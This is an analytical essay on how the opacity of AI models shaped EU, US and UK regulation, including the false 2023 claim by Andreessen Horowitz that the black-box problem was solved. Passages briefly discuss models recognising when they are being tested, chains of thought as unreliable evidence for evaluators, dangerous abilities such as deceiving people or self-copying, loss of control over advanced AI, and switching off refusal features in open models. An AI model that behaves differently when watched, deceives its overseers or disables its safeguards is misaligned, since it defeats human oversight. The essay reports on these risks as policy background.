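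Their argument also assumes that whoever builds an application can find and control the dangers in the model underneath. A small firm that builds a chatbot for patients on another company's model can ask the chatbot about chest pain a few hundred times before launch. But the firm usually doesn't know what data the model's developer used or what went wrong in the developer's own tests, and it may lack the money to test thousands of other situations. Because the model is opaque, the firm also can't inspect the network to rule out faults that its questions missed. The developer can't do this either, but it has more information and computing power, and when it finds a fault, it can fix it for every customer. These advantages are a good reason for the developer to do some of the testing.

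According to Kohn and van Neerven, the governments also acted under pressure from national AI companies, including Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral, which feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese rivals. This gives reason to doubt that the distinction between technology and application was the governments' only concern, though it does not show that the distinction was wrong.

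### What the other side meant by opacity

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a compromise proposal on 1 December 2023. It referred to "pervasive opacity" and argued that "we cannot govern what we cannot see". The argument was about developers' secrecy, although the wording suggests the opacity of the models themselves. CRFM's main evidence was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which it had published with other researchers in October. The researchers had scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each had disclosed about the data, labour and computing power used to build its main model, the model's size, abilities and risks, and how people were using it. Meta scored highest with 54 out of 100, OpenAI scored 48, and Amazon scored lowest with 12. The average was 37.

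These scores are good evidence of how little the companies published, but not of how little anyone understood the models.

CRFM wanted every commercial developer to publish a report on its data, computing power, evaluations, risks and safeguards. It judged that most of these items would have a "minimal cost" because developers already had the information. Its estimates left out lawyers' fees, and it admitted that they might be inaccurate. Developers of models with a large effect on society would also have to attack their own models in search of weaknesses (red-teaming), give independent auditors access and report harmful incidents. CRFM based its proposal partly on Parliament's text but replaced some of the heavier duties, and it did not include an interpretability requirement. It called the proposal a possible compromise, not its ideal law.

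Because the three governments also wanted developers to publish information about their models, CRFM could present disclosure as common ground. The harder questions were whether anyone would punish a company that disclosed nothing, and whether companies would have to look for unknown dangers.

Industry groups also based their arguments mostly on companies' secrecy. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) was a joint statement with the companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, hosted on the website of the French association Hub France IA. It dates from 24 October, so it responded to the Spanish presidency's plans, not to the three governments. It complained that companies were releasing powerful models in a "black closed approach", meaning that they kept the details to themselves. It also said that nobody knew how to evaluate such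 models properly, mainly because of the lack of transparency about their code, data and training.

Here the statement confuses the two problems. Disclosure would let evaluators check a model's training data and repeat the developer's tests, but much of their difficulty would remain, as Google DeepMind's later work on its open-weight model Gemma 2 showed.

Based on its diagnosis, the European AI Forum proposed that all developers document their models and do some red-teaming of their own. Those who also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. Developers of closed models would need outside red-teaming before launch and independent audits afterward. Aleph Alpha thus endorsed legal duties that went well beyond what the three governments proposed a few weeks later. If Kohn and van Neerven are right, the governments were acting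 partly on Aleph Alpha's behalf.

The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, sided with the three governments on 30 November. It wanted the law to focus on applications and feared that disclosure would expose European developers' trade secrets. But many of its members build products on other companies' models, and it noted that without documentation of what a model can do, these members may be legally liable for faults they cannot assess. It therefore asked for a clear list of minimum duties that developers would owe their customers.

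Safety campaigners came closest to arguing from model opacity. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) replied to the three governments that developers should test their models for cybersecurity, interpretability and predictability, and that this could not be done at the application level alone. It also dismissed model cards as self-assessments and voluntary codes as unenforceable, noting that the Commission could not stop X, formerly Twitter, from leaving a code on disinformation. The point about enforcement was strong and did not depend on any view about neural networks. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) made much the same objection, asking how a rule could be mandatory without any means of enforcing it. The demand for interpretability tests was weaker, because the institute did not say what such a test would involve or what result would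 count as a pass.

In *RCG Position Paper*, written in October for the organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, Bas (2023) called for independent experts to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities, such as deceiving people or copying themselves. His reason was that abilities can emerge unexpectedly as models grow. He also kept Parliament's interpretability requirement nearly word for word.

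Bas expected people to get better at understanding existing models, and he saw this as a reason to raise the threshold for strict rules over time. Because he proposed relaxing the rules once that understanding had arrived, rather than delaying them, he avoided the argument's main weakness, which is relying on understanding that people don't yet have.

Neither these groups nor the three governments said that anyone understood foundation models. They disagreed about who should bear the consequences of this ignorance, and how much companies could reduce it by publishing what they knew.

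### The duties that survived

Article 53 of the final Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers must also have a policy on complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The article mandates disclosure, but only the summary has to be public.

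The annex that lists the contents of the documentation includes, among the design details, "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". The annex for high-risk systems has the same phrase without "as applicable". For a short scoring formula, a company could explain that one parameter sets the weight of missed payments. Nobody can explain the parameters of a language model this way when it has 70 billion of them, and the words "as applicable" presumably mean that the provider doesn't have to.

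Article 55 further requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and attack. The Act omits Parliament's interpretability requirement. This omission did not depend on any claim that interpretability had been solved, and CRFM's compromise shows that people who wanted binding rules could also accept them without that requirement.

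The division into two levels resembles CRFM's proposal, but this is poor evidence of CRFM's influence. The Spanish presidency's draft had the same structure almost a month earlier, and CRFM acknowledged that it was following Spain.

The legislators still had to decide which models posed a systemic risk. Article 51 presumes this of any model whose training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the training computation of a language model at about six operations per parameter per token:

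$$
\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}
$$

By this estimate, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the threshold after training on about 24 trillion tokens, since $6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25}$.

The threshold is a response to model opacity. Inspectors cannot determine a model's capabilities by reading its parameters, but a company can count the computation used to train it before the model is used. Bas had recommended a first threshold ten times lower, which seven models exceeded at the time. He also listed the measure's drawbacks: algorithms improve, so later models need less computation for the same ability, and some specialised models are dangerous at a much smaller size. The European AI Forum went further and denied that computation corresponded to capability or risk at all. That was an exaggeration,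 because larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, although the amount of computation does not show what a particular model will do.

CRFM preferred to measure a model's effects on society, for example by its number of users. The Act also allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the number of business users is one of the criteria. The provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that the model poses no such risk.

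### Why open-source models got an exemption

Article 53 exempts providers from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The exemption for open-source models seems to have come late. In October 2023, according to Bas, the Council's and Parliament's drafts both applied their rules to general-purpose models or foundation models whether or not the provider released them under an open-source licence. He thought an exemption was acceptable for less powerful models, partly because outside researchers had made much of their progress in interpretability using open models. He opposed one for the most powerful models because a company can't withdraw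 a model or control its use after publishing it.

The reasons in the recitals are that open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and that publishing the parameters, architecture and information on use ensures "high levels of transparency and openness". The claim about transparency is partly right for developer secrecy, because anyone can examine such a model without the company's permission. But Meta scored only 54 out of 100 on the Transparency Index, even though it had made the parameters of its model Llama 2 available for download. The legislators noted that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data, so they kept the duty to publish a summary of it.

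The Act excuses providers of open models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The legislators wrote that transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse the provider of such a model from its duties, which include testing it. They did not claim that publishing a model's parameters removes its opacity, nor did they adopt the argument that open models are safe because people can inspect them.

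### The Code of Practice and the position in late 2026

The codes of conduct from the 2023 dispute survived as a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, which they must obey whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, while Meta refused.

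The chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. It calls for evaluations that are at least state-of-the-art, such as question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It does not require companies to explain their models' internal workings, but it mentions methods for making chains of thought more transparent as an example of an emerging safety measure that a company might use.

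The Code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own testing, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process or they cannot find qualified evaluators. After launch, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's chains of thought, if it has any.

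This access is considerably better than an ordinary customer's. Evaluators can see what a model could do if somebody removed its usual safeguards, and its chain of thought can reveal that it has identified a prompt as a possible test. But a company can provide this access through an online interface that accepts prompts and returns text. Evaluators who have only that interface cannot measure the activity inside the network, so they could not repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. They would depend heavily on the chain of thought, which is a less reliable guide for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models.

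The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and it can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. France, Germany and Italy had instead wanted a code of conduct without initial sanctions.

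The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) noted. The European Parliament and Council (2026) amended the Act that summer with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals, collected in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, give the legislators' reasons for postponing the high-risk rules and for giving the AI Office new enforcement powers. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026), the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring and credit software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery.

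The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards and other support that companies needed were not ready. It did not argue that hiring and credit software had become easier to understand. This software was the Commission's original example of why opacity called for a law. Its makers will not have to meet the Act's transparency and oversight requirements until more than six years after the Commission first proposed the Act.

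## The claim that the black-box problem had been solved: Andreessen Horowitz, 2023

In November 2023, the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies, told President Joe Biden that recent advances had solved the black-box problem. Neither side in the European dispute that month claimed that anyone understood foundation models. The firm made the same claim to the US Senate and to a committee of the House of Lords. Two of the people who had put their names to the firm's claim later admitted that it was false.

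### Three versions of one sentence

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and called for a study of models whose parameters anyone can download. On 3 November the firm posted on X a letter to Biden about the order's possible effects on open-source AI. The signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta.

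The signatories wrote that advocates of AI safety guidelines often mention the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". They said this ensured the integrity of open-source models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, quotes the whole sentence. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it, so they are not neutral about the firm. But the Senate has published a nearly identical sentence under the name of one of the firm's partners.

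Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023. He told the senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved" the black-box problem (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*).

The Lords evidence is harder to date. Its wording suggests that an American text came first, although the committee called for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by a British trade association. Fragments of the evidence, reproduced in Andreessen Horowitz's *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, include the claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial", in a passage that otherwise concerns Britain and the West. Casado's statement to the Senate contains the same words, which make sense there. Somebody apparently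 adapted an American document for the Lords and overlooked the phrase. If Anyone Builds It also places the British evidence after the letter to Biden.

| Text | Date | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Biden | 3 November 2023 | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" |
| Casado's statement to the Senate forum | 6 December 2023 | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" |
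| Evidence to the House of Lords | Probably after the letter, and before the committee's report of February 2024 | The same as in the letter |

It is less certain that the Lords evidence came after Casado's statement, because the firm may have based both on an earlier draft. The key sentence in the Lords evidence matches the letter and its passage on national security matches the statement, so the firm seems to have been reusing paragraphs from a shared set.

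None of the three versions of the sentence names the advance, the people who made it or a model that anyone had explained. This omission is especially awkward for Casado, who began his statement by complaining that people who predict human extinction offer "minimal or no data" and asked for decisions based on "factual, data-driven analysis". A year later he repeated the demand in the title of an essay, *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024).

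### Why the firm needed the claim

In his statement, Casado used the claim to argue against any ban or heavy restriction on open-source AI. His first reason was safety. He compared open source to peer review. He argued that when developers publish a program's code, thousands or even millions of people search it for flaws and quickly find and repair them, while a flaw in a closed system may remain hidden for a long time. Casado said that this public scrutiny "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary".

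This is a reasonable account of ordinary software. If a programmer publishes the code for a clinic's website, and one line lets in anybody who leaves the password blank, a stranger can read that line, see the mistake and send in a correction. Scrutiny sometimes fails, as it did with the Heartbleed bug, which sat in a widely used open-source encryption library for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. But once somebody noticed the faulty code, programmers could see exactly what was wrong and fix it.

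An open-weight language model also comes with code, but the code mainly specifies how the computer carries out the multiplications. Whether the model advises a man with chest pain to go to hospital depends on billions of parameters, none of which can be read as an instruction such as "tell him to rest". If the model gave the wrong advice, many volunteers could study the file without finding the cause. They would learn more by testing the model with questions about chest pain, which customers of a closed model can also do.

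Casado seems to have anticipated this objection, because he turned to black boxes immediately after praising public scrutiny. His argument about safety depended on the claim that the black-box problem had been solved. Unless researchers had learned to explain what a model's parameters do, he had no reason to expect that publishing a model would expose its faults the way publishing code does.

### What the firm could have meant

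Casado was explicit that he meant "the reasoning behind their conclusions", so the sentence cannot easily be read as a claim about access to the models. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so it is not a black box in the sense of a company secret. But this had been true of every open model from the day of its release and did not depend on recent advances.

He put "explainable" in quotation marks, so he might instead have been thinking of explainability. But such an explanation may not reflect what happened inside the model, so it can't guarantee the model's integrity.

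The most likely candidate for a real advance is Anthropic's work with sparse autoencoders, published a month before the letter. But that work covered only one layer of a tiny model, not the open models that companies and universities were using.

A better argument for openness is that access to a model's parameters helps auditors test and interpret it. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), which a group of organisations sent to the US government in March of that year during its study of open-weight models, makes this argument. The claim is true, because outsiders need the parameters to measure or change the activity inside the network, and it doesn't require the black-box problem to have been solved.

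If Anyone Builds It describes an example from the second half of 2024, when many language models gave the wrong answer if asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated this in a small version of Llama 3.1, one of Meta's open-weight models, which chose 9.11. They had recorded which texts made each part of the network most active, and had trained a second AI model to summarise the results in English. The summaries showed that some of the parts most active at the word "bigger" were associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activity associated with dates and verses, Llama gave the right answer.

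Transluce did not need Meta's permission for any of this, which supports the civil society groups' case. But the demonstration took place about a year after Andreessen Horowitz had declared the black-box problem solved, and it explained a single mistake about two numbers. Yudkowsky was impressed by the demonstration but remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program.

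Yudkowsky and Soares compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. They write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and how changing it would affect play. Casado's comparison with software required roughly this kind of understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability research is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be. That range is too wide to be a measurement, but even its optimistic end would mean that the black-box problem is far from solved.

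### If the claim had been true

Even if researchers had learned in the autumn of 2023 to explain any model, the firm's conclusion that heavy rules were unnecessary would not follow.

Even if the black-box problem had been solved, somebody would still have to use the new method. The Heartbleed bug survived for two years in code that anyone could read, because nobody had looked at the right lines carefully enough. Explaining a large model would presumably take experts and computing power, and a small company that downloads the model to build a chatbot for patients might assume that somebody else had done it. A law could require the developer to explain the model before release. The European Parliament had proposed an interpretability duty in June 2023, and one good reason to leave it out was that no company could explain a commercial model. If Andreessen Horowitz had been right, companies could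 have complied, so its premise supports a stricter law about as well as a weaker one.

People would also have to act on what they found. When volunteers repair an open-source program, its users can install the new version. The developer of an open-weight model can also publish a corrected version, but cannot take back copies of the old one or force anyone to switch. This hardly matters if the fault is a mistake about decimals, but it matters a great deal if the model gives good instructions for making a weapon, because the people who want those instructions will keep the old copy.

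Misuse is a particular problem for the firm's argument, because a fully explained model can still be dangerous when misused, and better understanding could make misuse worse. Anthropic's researchers got Claude to write a scam email by turning up one feature, which only Anthropic could do because it keeps the model's parameters private. But if researchers could label every part of an open-weight model, a criminal could use the labels to find whatever makes the model refuse and switch that off on his own computer. The labels would also help honest users, so this isn't a reason to stop the research.

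An explanation of a model would also not settle whether a particular use of it is acceptable. The same open model might write dialogue for a video game and sort patients in an emergency department, where a mistake that would be harmless in the game could kill someone. Even with an explanation, the hospital would need to check how the model performs on its own patients, have staff who can overrule it, and have a way to withdraw it.

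The firm's other arguments do not depend on whether anyone can explain a neural network, so its false premise does not refute them. Casado also told senators that restrictions on open source would concentrate power in a few large companies and shut out academics who cannot afford to train their own models. He feared that strict rules would cause the United States to lose its lead over China.

The US government eventually decided against restricting open models for the time being. O'Brien (2024) reported this in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* on 30 July 2024, when the study that Biden had ordered came out. The decision gave the firm much of what it had wanted on open models, but it is poor evidence that the claim about black boxes persuaded anybody. The civil society groups and others had argued for openness without that claim, and the firm's partner had stopped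 defending it by the time the study appeared.

### "Clearly incorrect"

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the firm's claim was false. He called it "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation", a remark quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on sparse autoencoders, said separately in 2024 that it was "quite accurate" to say that people don't understand how neural networks work.

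These people's careers depend on progress in interpretability, so they had good reason to welcome a report that their field had succeeded. The heads of the leading AI companies had commercial reasons to do the same. Yet Sam Altman of OpenAI in 2024, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in 2025, all acknowledged that people did not understand current models. Amodei recalled that for decades people had thought it impossible to understand what goes on inside a neural network, and he described how researchers had begun to change that. But he still wrote that opacity was a problem and that, among other things, it made it harder to judge whether an AI system is conscious. The letter to Biden could accurately have said that researchers had made a start.

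The blog Astral Codex Ten discussed the British version in February 2024. In a passage that Scene Wiki's *A16Z* reproduces, the blog's author wrote that no AI researcher would support the claim. He concluded that the firm either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury. The second charge goes too far, because perjury means lying under oath and the firm had sent the Lords an ordinary written submission. He also overlooked a third possibility, that people signed a text without checking it. LeCun, a very distinguished AI researcher, had his name on the letter to Biden.

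Carmack gave this explanation, saying that he "hadn't proofread" the letter and that the statement was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado also conceded, when pressed, that the claim was not true. Both admissions were circulating on X by June 2024, about seven months after the letter. The evidence for Carmack's admission is stronger, because *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him but only paraphrases Casado.

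Neither admission shows who wrote the sentence or what that person believed at the time. Carmack's does show that an expert may sign a letter without checking its claims. A White House official who saw the names of LeCun and Carmack, both of whom know a great deal about AI, could reasonably have assumed that they had checked the letter's one technical claim. Carmack had not, and he signed because he cared about something else in the letter, presumably open source.

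Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory contacted the American or British government to correct the claim, though they might not have heard of a private letter. The copy of Casado's statement on the website of Senator Chuck Schumer, who convened the forum, contains the original sentence, with no note that Casado withdrew it in an exchange on social media.

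### The claim in Britain

The committee that received the British version published its report, *Large language models and generative AI*, in February 2024. According to *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), a summary from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee thought the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted more effort to seize the technology's opportunities and action on near-term security and societal risks. It also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

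Some of this would have pleased the firm, which had also warned about regulatory capture. But a committee can reach these conclusions without believing that anyone has explained a language model. It may think a government worries too much about remote catastrophes because they are unlikely, or because fraud and cyberattacks are more urgent. The committee still wanted action on security risks, so it did not accept that openness makes rules unnecessary. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) called its opening chapter "The Goldilocks problem", which suggests it was looking for a middle course. Its headline findings do not include the claim that the black-box problem had been solved, and the overlap on regulatory capture is too general to show that the firm influenced them.

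On 21 November 2024, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, opened the Lords debate on its report (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Casado and Carmack had conceded the point at least five months earlier, so the firm had plenty of time to correct its evidence.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had meanwhile started from the opposite premise. In its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024, the committee accepted that the reasoning behind some models' outputs may be unknowable. It concluded that if people cannot see a model's reasoning, they need to test its outputs more thoroughly. A regulator can measure how often a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest, for example, even if nobody can find out why it does so. The committee thus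 avoided the firm's mistake of treating inspection of a model as the main way to make it safe.

The committee's argument does not imply that a model needs no tests if people *can* see its reasoning, but the firm relied on an inference of this kind.

Testing outputs also requires access to the model, which closed developers can refuse, while open-weight developers give it to everyone. The Commons committee was concerned by reports that some companies had not let the AI Safety Institute, the UK government body that evaluates advanced models, test theirs before release. It wanted the government to name any that had refused. Parliament dissolved for a general election two days after the report came out, so the government of the day had little opportunity to act on the recommendations.

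## The US Senate, 2023 and 2024: conflicting testimony and what the senators wrote

The senators who received Martin Casado's statement that the black-box problem was solved also heard nearly the opposite from scientists. This disagreement mattered to them because Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had already made explainability one of the four aims of his plan for AI legislation.

### Schumer's black box

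Schumer presented the plan on 21 June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (CSIS, 2023). Its four aims were security, accountability, protecting the foundations of democracy, and explainability. In the prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he called explainability "perhaps the greatest challenge we face on AI". He said that even the experts don't always know why these systems produce the answers they do.

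That was accurate. Schumer inferred that the other three aims might fail without explainability, because users could not find out where an answer came from or why the system produced it instead of another. He wanted Congress to require companies to tell users both things in simple terms. But he did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, which he regarded as their most valuable intellectual property.

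Schumer's remedy does not fit the problem he described, because companies can't explain what their own experts don't understand. If a law required a simple explanation, companies would probably give one, and nobody could check whether it was true. Showing where an answer came from is easier, at least when a chatbot has looked something up and can link to the page. Schumer treated explaining an answer and showing its source as a single requirement, and left companies and experts to work out how to meet it.

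### The Judiciary hearings of May and July 2023

A Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was already holding hearings. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared in May and submitted a written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023). He suggested that a new agency license the most capable models, and he assured the senators that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release.

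The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) records that Blumenthal brought a list of possible rules to the July hearing, including outside tests and audits, data access for researchers, and licences for companies doing high-risk development. In his opening remarks he justified these rules by citing the dangers of AI and Congress's slow response to social media. He called the voluntary promises that companies had just made to the White House "unspecific and unenforceable". Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was worried about the power of a few large companies and wanted Americans to be able to sue them. Neither senator based his opening argument on models being hard to understand.

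Dario Amodei of Anthropic mentioned interpretability, which he defined as the science of trying to understand why AI systems behave as they do. But he spent most of his short remarks on the danger that AI could help people misuse biology. Anthropic had studied that danger for six months with biosecurity experts. Testers can investigate it by asking a model for help and having biologists judge its answers.

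In September 2023 a Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Transparency was by then a popular aim in the Senate, but the word had more than one meaning. Senators used it for disclosure by companies, and Schumer used it for explanations of a model's individual answers.

### November 2023: explanations for people who are refused a loan

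Schumer thought ordinary hearings, with five minutes of questions per senator, were too slow for AI. He and three colleagues therefore held nine "AI Insight Forums" that autumn. The seventh, on 29 November, covered copyright, intellectual property, transparency and explainability in three hours. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he expected to reach the last two topics in the second half. The participants met the senators in private, but Schumer released their written statements, according to WRAL TechWire's *AI safety is imperative* (2023).

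Michael Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso, began his statement by quoting Schumer on the black box. In the text the Senate published, he agreed that neural networks can be "virtually impossible to understand" but said transparent AI was "available today". His alternative, instance-based learning, keeps the original records and answers a question by looking up the most similar ones. To decide on Jane Doe's mortgage, a program might find the 10 past applicants who most resemble her. If the bank approved all 10, the program recommends approval and can show the records. If the bank approved six and refused four, the program reports that its answer is uncertain.

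A program needs a way to measure resemblance. In a common textbook version, the distance between two applicants $x$ and $z$ is

$$
d(x,z)=\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(x_j-z_j)^2}
$$

where $x_j$ and $z_j$ are their values for an item such as income or debt, and $w_j$ is the weight of that item. The weights matter a great deal. Jane's nearest neighbours may all be successful applicants if income has the largest weight, and mostly unsuccessful ones if her postcode does. An inspector can read a short list of weights and ask the bank to defend it, which is a real advantage over a neural network. The method also repeats old injustices, since a bank that used to refuse women unfairly will have records full of such refusals, but at least the inspector can see them.

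Capps wanted the law to require transparency for decisions on matters such as parole, medical treatment, college admissions and credit. He accepted black boxes for customer-service chatbots. He was making the argument for understandable alternatives, and he sensibly limited it to the kinds of decisions for which they exist. His weakest claim was that instance-based learning now matches the quality of more complex methods. He said banks and governments were using it but gave no test results.

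Cynthia Rudin, the Duke University computer scientist who had objected to the word "explainability" in 2019, also wanted people to use readable models. She told the senators that after-the-fact explanations of a black box often misrepresent how it works, particularly in medical imaging. She singled out LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for estimating which inputs mattered most to an output. If she was right, a company could obey the kind of law that Schumer had proposed and still mislead its customers. Her criticism does not rule out the kind of explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested in 2025, a description of how different data would have changed the result.

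Other participants raised different problems. Andrew Trask runs OpenMined, which builds tools for studying private data. In his statement, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), he complained that independent researchers could rarely get direct access to leading AI systems. He proposed software that would let a researcher ask, for example, whether using an AI system is associated with worse mental health. The software would combine the company's records with medical records and return the answer without showing the researcher either set. This could greatly reduce the problem of developer secrecy, but it would not explain why the system gave a particular user the answer it did, so Trask's hope of "perfect transparency around important safety questions" was too high.

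The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI* (2023) dealt mainly with copyright and left explainability to colleagues. It also made a version of the argument for waiting, saying that ChatGPT was not yet a year old, people did not yet grasp all its uses, and cautious rules might block good uses. The foundation therefore recommended narrow rules in well-understood areas and more technical staff for Congress. Progress in interpretability would not have resolved this uncertainty about what people would do with AI.

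At the end of the afternoon, Schumer concluded that "we must be able to understand why AI systems produce the answers they do". His *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023) gave priority to finance, health care and criminal justice, much as Capps had. He still expected companies to take the lead in making their systems understandable, and did not propose that banks or courts use readable systems.

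### December 2023: who should bear the cost of not knowing

The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about risk and "doomsday scenarios". The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists 15 participants besides Schumer, including Casado. Several of the others contradicted Casado in writing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, called language models black boxes in his *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023) because their internals are "largely impossible to understand", even though people can examine them. That was a fair description of commercial models at the time. He also wrote that "we have no understanding" of their principles of operation, which was slightly too strong, since Anthropic's researchers had just explained some features of a tiny language model.

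Russell concluded that developers should have to prove to regulators that a system is safe before they release it. At a minimum, they should prove that it will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A chatbot that produces no libel when asked about 10,000 politicians could still defame the next one, so regulators who insisted on proof would have had to keep every language model off the market. Russell hoped such rules would push developers to invent more predictable systems. He also compared them to the rules for medicines, but those require trials, which fall well short of proof.

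Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, asked for rules closer to those for medicines. In his *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he wrote that developers reward models for good behaviour and penalise them for bad, but "cannot verify exactly which goals this process embeds". He wanted developers of potentially catastrophic systems to provide scientific evidence that the systems would be "sufficiently safe", and he wanted regulators to have an off-switch.

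Bengio had a good reason for putting the burden on developers. If the government has to find the danger, a fault that nobody can see counts in the company's favour. If the company has to demonstrate safety, not knowing whether a model has such faults counts against release, so the company has a reason to pay for research that would help it find out. But Bengio wanted the demonstration before a model's full training, when there is no finished model to examine. He acknowledged that people often don't know what an advanced system will be like before they build it, and suggested using the amount of computation to decide which projects need controls. That would identify the projects to worry about, but developers still wouldn't know what evidence to submit.

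Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI, drew the most drastic conclusion. In his submission, *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he wrote of AI systems that "we currently have no real understanding of how they work". He argued that people would need a deep understanding of smarter-than-human AI to give it goals that match their own, and that without that understanding they would lose control of it and probably die out. The quoted claim supports caution, but does not by itself show that extinction is the likely outcome. For that, Bourgon relied on further arguments about how machines more intelligent than people would behave.

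Bourgon wanted a government office that could license the development of frontier models and, eventually, an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed that it was safe. In the meantime, companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the new US AI Safety Institute. He noted in a footnote that President Biden's executive order made companies report their evaluations but did not clearly oblige them to run any. A company that must report bad results but need not test for them has a reason not to test. Bourgon did not claim that tests could replace understanding. He summarized the discussion in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) by saying that the methods of the last fifty years would not work for the coming systems.

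Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund, rejected most of this. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but governments regulate cars, medical devices and weapons rather than motors. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument in Brussels a few weeks earlier. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because engineers know what a motor will do in a blender, while a hospital that builds on a language model may discover an ability or a fault that its developer did not know about.

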